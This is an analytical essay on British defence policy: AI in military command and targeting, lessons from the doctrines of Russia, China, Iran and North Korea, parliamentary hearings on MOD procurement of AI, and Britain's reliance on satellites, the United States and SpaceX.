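AI could change every step of the convoy operation. Satellites, drones, ships and civilian phones would produce far more data than analysts could read, and software would combine it and pick out vehicles to examine more closely. Simulations running much faster than real time could then compare ways of attacking the battery. A person would still make the major decisions, especially about using force. Uncrewed systems might carry out part of the attack.

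Getting permission may be the slowest step, because senior leaders usually keep the authority for offensive cyber attacks to themselves. The software could produce a plan in seconds and the force could still wait hours for approval to cut the radar link. Black and colleagues therefore want clearer rules on who can approve what, including what machines are allowed to do. It is also hard to judge whether a cyber attack worked, because armed forces have much less practice at this than at telling whether a bomb destroyed a truck.

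AI also brings new ways to fail. An enemy can poison the data that a system learns from, and a polished display can lead a commander to trust one source too much. The paper draws on a dilemma described by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty, but they then have to worry about whether the AI will fail. If they found in a crisis that an enemy had tampered with it, they might doubt that their other capabilities would work or survive, and escalate while they still could. This is another way that the "use it or lose it" fear in the 2024 study could arise.

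In the last of the four papers, Lucas, Harrison and colleagues (2024) warned that the MOD cannot buy a new command system off the shelf and will have to build one in stages while the old systems are still running.

### What the team drew from four adversaries

The more a force depends on its connections, the more an enemy gains by breaking them. Black and Lynch (2020) made this point about NATO in *Cyber Threats to NATO from a Multi-Domain Perspective*, and it is the most useful lesson of the 2022 report on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The researchers had only three weeks in 2020, and relied on open sources and five interviews with RAND's own experts. They found no explicit multi-domain doctrine in any of the four countries, so they inferred a good deal from how each one organised and equipped its forces.

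Chinese military writers describe modern war as a confrontation between systems. They propose attacking the links and hubs that let an enemy fleet fight as one, rather than destroying it ship by ship. An attack on the convoy could involve jamming the drone's signal so that its pictures never reach the aircraft. The similar Russian idea of "disorganisation" is to disrupt the enemy's command and seize an advantage early in a war.

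North Korea turned to other methods after clashes with the South exposed the limits of its conventional forces. By some reports it spends 10–20% of its military budget on cyber operations, and its special forces prepare to seize or disable South Korean command posts.

Iran, by contrast, expects an American attack to knock out its headquarters, so its "mosaic" doctrine prepares local commanders to fight on without instructions. Of the four, Iran offers the most direct lesson in how to keep operating after the network fails.

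When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its air and ground forces coordinated badly and failed to take Kyiv. Black and colleagues had noted serious obstacles to integration, but they had also credited Russia with learning from its earlier wars in Chechnya, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria. They had warned that Russian and Chinese ambitions exceeded what their forces could do, and that warning has proved more accurate than the report's account of Russian theory.

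### One headquarters or many

A commander who fears attack can put a headquarters in a hardened bunker, which is difficult to move or hide. The commander can instead scatter the staff across several small sites, but they then have to communicate more, and their radio signals help the enemy find them. Every backup also costs money that may be wasted.

The command paper proposes using several forms of command at once. A headquarters in Britain, far from the fighting, could pool all the data and run things centrally. Once jamming cut off the force at sea, its captains would act on what they knew of the commander's intentions. The authors acknowledge that switching from one form to the other is dangerous, because people are confused and an enemy might choose that moment to strike. A medium-sized force also has to pay to train its people in both.

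Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, also rejects the idea of one network for everything. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, he writes that scattered headquarters have to automate much of their work, but automation needs data that people can reach remotely, which gives hackers a way in. He wants command systems that get worse gradually and predictably under jamming, so that units know what they will lose.

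Burdette (2026) and six colleagues favour decentralised command more firmly in a later RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They examine four contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They advise US forces to look for uses of AI that build on mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it.

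This approach is closer to Iran's mosaic defence than to the Pentagon's Uber model. It suits a war in which both sides attack each other's networks, but it depends on a culture of mission command that armies may not have. Black and his co-authors had noted that some analysts regard mission command in most NATO forces as more myth than reality. AI could weaken it further, because a general who can see every platoon live will be tempted to direct them all.

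### The 2024 hearing and the say-do gap

The MOD has struggled to adopt much simpler AI than this. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) records a hearing on 20 February that year with Black, Simona Soare, a lecturer in strategy and technology at Lancaster University, and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal who had run joint force development. Stringer said he left the MOD frustrated by a "say-do gap", an American general's phrase. He said people had learned the buzzwords and were applying them to programmes they already wanted.

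Black put much of the gap down to how officials experience risk. An official who spends £100 million on a system that fails may have to explain it to a minister and could lose their career, but will probably never be blamed for trying nothing new while Britain gradually loses its military advantage. For Ukrainian officials, failing to experiment is the greater risk, because they could lose their country.

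He gave US Special Operations Command as a peacetime exception. It seats the person buying the equipment next to the people who will use it, so the buyer knows that "Dave is going on a mission in two weeks' time" and may get shot if the purchase goes wrong.

The same fear could explain some of the other problems Black described. Officers write requirements in too much detail, asking for a "lump of metal" of a certain size and speed, which shuts out firms that might solve the problem another way. A detailed specification is safer for its author, who can say that the supplier failed to meet it.

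Governments also rarely cancel old programmes to pay for AI, because they have already spent so much money and political effort on them. Soare estimated that Britain spent nearly £1 billion a year on defence AI, about twice as much as France or Germany, but a lot of its wider digital budget went on maintaining and upgrading existing systems. Her figures suggest that how the money is spent matters at least as much as the funding shortage described in the 2024 study.

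Small trials often succeed but lead to nothing further. A service tests an uncrewed vehicle on Salisbury Plain and learns something, but the budget for the next ten years is already full. The services also duplicate each other's work. Stringer said that two senior officers, friends in the same headquarters, had been working on exactly the same problem without knowing it.

The MOD also lacks the influence over AI companies that it has over BAE Systems, for which it is a very large customer. Small AI firms may want its business but can't survive the wait. Soare said a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to stay in business, while government agencies often log promising companies in a spreadsheet and take months to contact them.

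Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Sir Jeremy Quin, a committee member who was well placed to know as a former defence procurement minister, recalled that nobody had ever told him that an innovative project was failing and should be closed so the money could be reused.

### How a project can score well and achieve nothing

Black told the committee that a strategy can be measured by its inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. He said the MOD was comfortable measuring inputs and activities, and sometimes outputs. A hypothetical project to predict when helicopter parts will fail shows why those measures are not enough.

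The MOD spends £12 million on the project and hires 30 people, so the inputs are on target. The team carries out its planned activities, meeting engineers every fortnight and running trials at two bases. Its output is a model that predicts nine out of ten failures and is installed on every maintenance computer. The outcome that matters is how many helicopters the squadron can fly on a given day, and that number has not changed, because new parts take eight months to arrive.

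Paying only for outcomes would cause a different problem. If the supplier earned a bonus for each extra helicopter ready to fly, it could strip parts from aircraft in storage, hit its target in the first year and leave a shortage for the second. Black suggested adding "resilience metrics" to detect this kind of gaming. In this example, one such metric could be the number of spare parts left at the end of each year.

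Soare found the same weakness in the Defence AI Strategy of 2022. The only measures of progress in its text were bureaucratic, such as producing an implementation plan within a year, and the MOD had not published that plan.

### Black's remedies

Mark Francois, a Conservative member, asked whether the MOD should buy more AI through its urgent procurement route, which skips much of the usual process. Black agreed, but said that the existing rules, which run to about 600 pages, already allowed a good deal of flexibility and that officials needed the confidence to use it. Urgent purchases would still leave the problem of scaling, because systems that work need a permanent place in the budget.

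Stringer, who had once run the urgent programme, wanted to combine it with software firms' practice of releasing a basic version, seeing how people use it and continuing to improve it. He said a drone design may last only a few weeks in Ukraine before the other side learns to defeat it, so a perfect product that arrives late is useless.

Black also wanted the MOD to make it good for an officer's career to try an idea for six months, learn from it and shut it down. He thought most managers would currently see that as a disaster. This may be his best proposal, since it directly addresses the fear of visible failure, but it is difficult to carry out. A promotion board has to distinguish a sensible experiment from a badly run one, often after the officer has moved to another post.

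Black said that everyone involved also needs some AI literacy. Commanders, buyers and personnel staff should understand enough to see how AI might help or disrupt their own work, but generals don't need to write code. Keeping specialists is harder, because the MOD can't match private-sector salaries and, as Stringer complained, moves people to new jobs just as they become expert. Black thought a sense of purpose and the chance to do "some cool stuff" would attract some of them if the MOD also offered decent housing and support for families.

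Britain can also share the work through AUKUS, its defence partnership with Australia and the United States, whose second "pillar" covers advanced technologies such as AI. Black wanted the three countries to agree on common requirements, so that companies would have a larger market, and to share facilities such as Australia's huge test ranges. American export rules had been a major barrier, but in August 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing. Black had also told the same hearing that multinational programmes add cost, complexity and delay, so AUKUS will probably help most where the three countries already want the same thing.

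Britain would still have to choose a few strengths to keep under national control, using the MOD's "own, collaborate, access" framework. Black said this was harder for software than for tanks, because the supplier keeps changing the product after the sale. He also warned that by embracing AI, Britain could become dependent on countries that might be unreliable.

### Where the witnesses differed

Stringer thought any new AI strategy would be out of date by the time it appeared, and would rather have put the effort into changing procurement. Black defended the 2022 strategy as a document meant to last, and said the MOD should finish carrying it out before writing another. Soare agreed that carrying it out came first, but thought it would eventually need revising because it lacked clear measures of success and a timetable.

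Stringer also argued for the most central control. He wanted a stronger military headquarters that would set the services real problems, such as how to drive the Russian navy out of the Black Sea without a navy. He was wary of appointing a single official for AI because that person might hold conferences about the technology in the abstract. Soare, who paid more attention to the market, wanted the MOD to attract more private investment and to reach small firms through the large contractors and start-up programmes that already worked with them.

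When Francois said the bureaucracy could not keep up with AI, Black agreed, but said the MOD only has to be "faster than the other guy", not as agile as the fastest company in Silicon Valley. This is a sensible standard, because safety and public accountability slow a ministry down for good reasons. But it is still hard to meet against Russia, which has repeatedly redesigned its Shahed drones during the war.

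Black made a more doubtful argument about the fighter aircraft Britain is developing with Italy and Japan. He said that if Britain could upgrade it quickly, adversaries would not know what they would face in the second year of a war. This uncertainty, he argued, would help deter them and force them to spend money preparing for several possibilities. But the 2024 study treats the same kind of uncertainty as a danger in a crisis, and Black did not tell the committee how Britain could avoid that danger while still deterring adversaries.

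### Changes since the hearing

In its January 2025 report, the Defence Committee took up the witnesses' main complaint, finding that the MOD's actions had not matched its rhetoric and that the department still treated AI as a novelty. The committee called for better data, computing and skills, and for easier access for smaller firms.

The larger changes came with that year's Strategic Defence Review and related reforms. The Chief of the Defence Staff now commands the heads of the army, navy and air force through a new Military Strategic Headquarters, much as Stringer had wanted. The government promised to spend at least 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies and to sign contracts for some commercial products within three months. It also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services by 2027.

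In Black's terms, a budget share is an input, a new headquarters is an activity, and the targeting web would be an output. The MOD could deliver the web on time without making the forces any more effective. A fairer test would be to run an exercise like the convoy operation, with the opposing side jamming the links, and see whether the force could find and hit the launchers faster than it can today.

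## Space security and military dependence on satellites

The targeting web would depend heavily on satellites, as most Western military operations already do. Navigation satellites, such as the American GPS satellites, broadcast precise time signals that let a missile or ship calculate its position. Communications satellites carry orders beyond the horizon. Imaging satellites photograph the ground or scan it with radar, which works at night and through cloud. Infrared satellites detect missile launches.

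An enemy can disrupt these services without touching a satellite. Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal with a stronger one, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, which can make a ship misjudge its position. In the Defence Committee's *Defence Space* (2025), Juliana Suess of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs said that GPS jamming in Ukraine had affected weapons such as HIMARS rocket launchers.

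Satellites can also approach other satellites to inspect or attack them. The United States, China, Russia and India have each hit a satellite with a missile fired from Earth. American intelligence agencies believe Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to detonate in orbit. Suess said the weapon would destroy nearby satellites at once and damage others through radiation. It could leave low Earth orbit, where more than 80% of satellites fly, unusable for at least a year.

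### Black's argument to the Lords

On 19 May 2025 Black gave evidence to the House of Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee (2025) with Bleddyn Bowen, who teaches astropolitics at Durham University. Black began with the falling price of launch, which the UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) puts at less than a twentieth of its level in the space shuttle era. Cheaper launch makes businesses viable that were once too expensive, so more countries and companies use space for more purposes. RAND had considered where this might lead in *Future uses of space out to 2050*, a 2022 study for the UK Space Agency. Its researchers surveyed a variety of possible uses and looked for "game-changers", so the study explores possibilities more than it makes forecasts.

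Black argued that countries have come to depend on space much faster than they have learned to protect it. They need to protect more than the satellites, because an attacker can also target the ground stations that send commands and receive data, the radio links, or the companies that supply them.

At a later hearing, Black gave the example of Viasat, a commercial satellite company that served the Ukrainian government. Hackers attacked it on the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, disabling customers' modems but not the satellite itself. As a result, operators of German wind farms lost remote contact with thousands of turbines. Black said the wind farms stopped working, but the turbines kept turning.

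Black argued that adversaries have noticed how much British and American forces depend on satellites. These forces rely on precision more than numbers, and satellites provide that precision. China and Russia studied how easily such forces beat Iraq in the two Gulf wars and concluded that satellites were both a strength and a weakness.

The argument is persuasive, but it treats China and Russia too much alike. Suess pointed out that China needs its own satellites to find targets, so debris from a missile attack would hurt it, while Russia has less to lose. Black also said the growing number of satellites creates vulnerability, yet he recommended large constellations because they can survive losses. Both can be true, since a large constellation protects against missiles but its satellites may all depend on one ground network or one piece of software.

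He also wanted Britain to get better at interpreting what it sees in orbit. If a radar shows a Russian satellite moving close to a British one, the track gives its position and speed but not its purpose. The satellite could be taking photographs, drifting after a fault or preparing to attack. A government that had only the track could mistake an inspection for the start of a war. Specialists call the tracking "space situational awareness" and the wider understanding, including intent, "space domain awareness".

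### Choosing what to own

Britain can't afford to own every kind of satellite it uses. Under the "own, collaborate, access" framework, it can control a capability itself, develop one with allies or industry, or obtain a service from somebody else. The Ministry of Defence asked RAND to help it choose among these options, and *Realising the Ambitions of the UK's Defence Space Strategy* (Retter, Black and Ogden, 2022) provides a flowchart of 13 questions.

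Imaging satellites show how it works. Bowen told the Lords that Britain builds the Storm Shadow long-range missile but usually relies on foreigners, mostly Americans, for the data to aim it. When Britain gave the missiles to Ukraine, it could not supply much targeting data with them. Suppose the MOD wants fresh pictures of enemy missile launchers every hour:

1. Officials first ask whether existing equipment could do the job. The MOD launched Tyche, its first optical imaging satellite, in August 2024, but one satellite can't pass over the same place every hour.
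2. They then ask whether guaranteed national control is non-negotiable, for instance because the capability is critical to fighting a war. If it is, the answer is "must own".
3. If not, they look for something ready-made from allies or the market. If it exists, they should normally use it, unless the MOD wants to develop a British product.
4. If nothing suitable exists, they check whether there is time to develop it, whether Britain has the technology and skills, and whether partners want the same thing. If there is no time and the MOD can't tolerate a temporary gap, it "must access" the best available substitute.

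Later questions test whether the choice would cause problems elsewhere. For pictures of launchers in wartime, the answer at the second step is probably yes, which leads to "must own" before anyone has considered how long a constellation would take to build. Black described the tool differently to the Lords. He said that if Britain needs something now and its industry would take five or ten years to make it, the country will "just have to suck it up" and depend on others. His spoken version is more realistic than the printed chart, and implies that Britain should buy pictures now and build its own satellites for later.

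The temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent or failing in a war. The UK government's *Space Warrior 24* (2024) describes an MOD workshop that tested whether buying commercial services uses resources more efficiently than owning satellites, and examined what a contract would need to include to keep the service going as peace turned to war. Policy Exchange, a London think tank, complained that the MOD had given itself "maximum flexibility" in using the framework, and wanted a wider political debate about the mix. The flowchart would not settle that debate, because in less clear-cut cases its users have to weigh cost, security, influence and industrial benefit without a common unit, and choose most of the weights themselves.

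In July 2025, Black applied the same reasoning to the digital targeting web in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2025). He said that if war is possible in the late 2020s, Britain can't build all the technology itself in time. He said it can insist on controlling its own data, avoid contracts that tie it to one supplier, and train troops to fight when the system fails. He cited Ukraine, which built its Delta command software and an AI targeting tool called Avengers during the war while relying on others for some parts.

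Targeting is the clearest link between AI and satellites in this evidence. Bowman, the Palantir witness, had told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that computer vision could search satellite images for possible targets. A country that owned the software but got its images from others would still depend on those suppliers.

### Spending and priorities

Black told the Lords that Britain spends about 0.02% of GDP on civil space, roughly the same share as Romania, and that 75% of the UK Space Agency's budget goes to the European Space Agency. Official figures support both claims. The *Government response to the UK Engagement with Space Committee report* puts the agency's funding at nearly £3.5 billion over five years. That is about £0.7 billion a year, or 0.023% of a GDP of around £3 trillion. But the 2026 strategy also counts astronomy research and membership of the EU's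 Copernicus observation programme as civil space spending, which would bring the total to between 0.03% and 0.04% of GDP.

The UK government's *Space firms to scale up and thrive in Britain with government backing* provides a rough check on the ESA share. It lists £1.7 billion for ESA programmes and more than £500 million for national ones, which puts ESA's share at about three-quarters. Much of the ESA money returns as contracts for British companies, but it does not give Britain a large programme under its own control.

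Bowen thought Britain had "too many little things" while other countries had fewer, bigger and more coherent programmes. He called the official approach "strategy by listicle" because officials listed every capability but committed to almost none. He considered ISTARI, the MOD's imaging programme, an experiment with five or six satellites, whereas Japan, India, South Korea and Taiwan wanted dozens for finding targets.

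Black agreed that Britain had spread its money too thinly, but he put more weight on how it designs its forces. He wanted many cheaper satellites instead of one or two "exquisite" ones, commercial services wherever possible, and alternatives on the ground. He also warned that clever prioritisation could not replace money. He told the committee that his research had informed both the civil and military space strategies, so he was partly judging how the government had carried out plans he had helped to shape.

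Britain already has one big national space programme, Skynet, which provides secure military communications and leaves little money for anything else. Bowen and Mackie (2026), in *New UK defence plan fails to deliver on space*, found that the Defence Investment Plan gave Skynet £2.3 billion of its £3.2 billion for space, and that the next Skynet satellite is two years late. The plan set aside £880 million for surveillance and for protecting or attacking satellites, but did not explain how this related to ISTARI.

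The government published its new space strategy on 8 September 2026, covering civil and military spending of £7.8 billion to 2029/30. The Next Web's *UK space strategy puts £7.8bn behind defence, satellites and ESA to 2030* noted that the government did not say how much of this was new. The strategy's four priorities are satellite communications, space domain awareness, servicing and building in orbit, and launch. Imaging, which Bowen had wanted Britain to own more of, is not among them, although the government promises a UK-owned and operated system by 2035.

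The government has also adopted some of the backups Black wanted. It estimates that losing satellite navigation for a day would cost Britain £1.4 billion, and it is spending £71 million on eLoran, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that can provide position and time without satellites.

### The United States and SpaceX

Black appeared before another Lords committee, the International Relations and Defence Committee, on 12 November 2025 with Peter Hays, who teaches space policy at George Washington University. In *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), Black said that Britain was more integrated into American military space work than any other ally. It hosts an early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales, the two countries had manoeuvred satellites together that September, and the first head of UK Space Command now held a senior post in the US Space Force.

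Black argued that building more British capability would strengthen Britain's relationship with the United States. British systems give the Americans a backup if an enemy damages theirs, which increases Britain's influence. Britain can also use these systems if American help is unavailable. In May he had suggested moving from a partnership of perhaps 95:5 to one of 80:20. In November he said that it "does not have to be a zero-sum game".

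This works only if Britain can run its contribution alone. A radar that needs American software or data would please Washington but offer little protection if relations broke down, and Bowen said recent American rhetoric had shaken his faith in the United States. The 2026 strategy therefore calls for "nationally separable" systems, which Britain can share with allies but also operate independently. Separability is a useful test, but it can't remove the largest dependencies, which Hays listed as GPS, missile warning and launch. Bowen thought a British version of GPS was far beyond the country's means.

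RAND research for the US Department of Defense found that Pentagon offices dealt with allies separately and that secrecy rules made cooperation harder, according to Payload's *DoD needs better plan to partner with allies in orbit*. Black said some American officers marked documents as closed to foreigners by default. His most ambitious idea was a space agreement modelled on the one under which Britain and the United States share nuclear technology.

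The peers were more worried about Elon Musk. Lord Bruce said that Musk controlled 7,000 satellites and had threatened to suspend their service in some situations, and asked how Britain could rely on that. Black accepted that the dependency was real but said it differed between markets. Britain can buy satellite pictures from several companies, and it has alternatives to Musk's Starlink internet service, such as OneWeb. SpaceX is harder to replace for launches, because no other company matches its price and scale.

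Black said a British SpaceX was "never going to happen". A small British launch industry might still be useful for replacing a satellite quickly during a war, if the MOD became its main customer and paid more than SpaceX would charge. The government has since announced plans to invest £30 million in SaxaVord Spaceport in Shetland. The money would help build the site but would not provide the steady military orders Black had in mind.

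Hays doubted that even the United States had a clear way to reduce its reliance on SpaceX. He was troubled that a private individual could decide when the use of force was acceptable, a power that normally belongs to states.

Hays and Black also disagreed about NATO's warning that an attack in space could trigger Article 5, its mutual defence clause. Black thought a red line would help to deter attacks. Hays replied that the allies did not agree on what counted as an attack, so a joint response was less certain than after an invasion. His doubt applies most to jamming and hacking, which don't destroy anything and which Black said an enemy could deny. Hays thought space warfare had already begun in 2023, when Israel started intercepting Houthi missiles above the atmosphere.

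### Britain as a broker of rules

In his 2023 evidence on autonomous weapons, Black suggested that Britain could draw on its experience in space when deciding how to approach an AI arms race. In space, Britain had given up one kind of weapon as irresponsible, invested in others to stay credible, and positioned itself as a "convening power" between the United States and China. Smaller countries might suspect either superpower of writing rules to protect its own position. They had less reason to suspect Britain, which also had enough legal and technical expertise for others to take it seriously.

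Britain gave up little in October 2022 when it promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, because it had never carried one out. The United States, which had carried out such tests, had already made the same promise. That December, 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling on other states to do the same, while Russia and China voted against it.

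Britain had also started a UN working group on responsible behaviour in space, which Black briefed in Geneva. The group ended later in 2023 without agreeing a report. Black told the science diplomacy hearing that "the usual suspects", Russia, China and Iran, had blocked it, and that two rival efforts were under way. He still thought the group had achieved something, because Britain had helped countries with only one or two space policy officials to understand the problems. That is plausible, but Black took part in the process himself, and Britain did not bring the major powers together.

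By July 2025 Black was more cautious about brokers in general. He said meaningful agreement on either AI or space would be very difficult without some trust between Washington and Beijing. In the meantime, countries could publish what they were doing and explain why it was safe. He also called influence over rules "a wasting asset" that Britain has to keep renewing with real science, technology and companies.

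Britain may find it harder to act as a neutral party in space. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rethinking Britain's defence space posture* (2025) urged it to follow the United States towards anti-satellite weapons and to contribute to Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan. The 2026 strategy partly matches this advice. It commits Britain to "Control of Space", including offensive operations and the ability to deny adversaries freedom of action there, but also promises to work at the UN to prevent an arms race.

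The comparison applies only partly to AI. Britain probably has more to offer on AI, since Black and Pia Hüsch, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, both told the July hearing that it was a leading voice on AI safety and standards. But a destructive missile test leaves debris that other countries can track and that endangers everyone's satellites, including those of the country that fired. A country can break a promise about military AI without leaving any such trace. Britain would also have to give up something it wants, because it is buying autonomous weapons and has refused to define them for fear of encouraging a ban.
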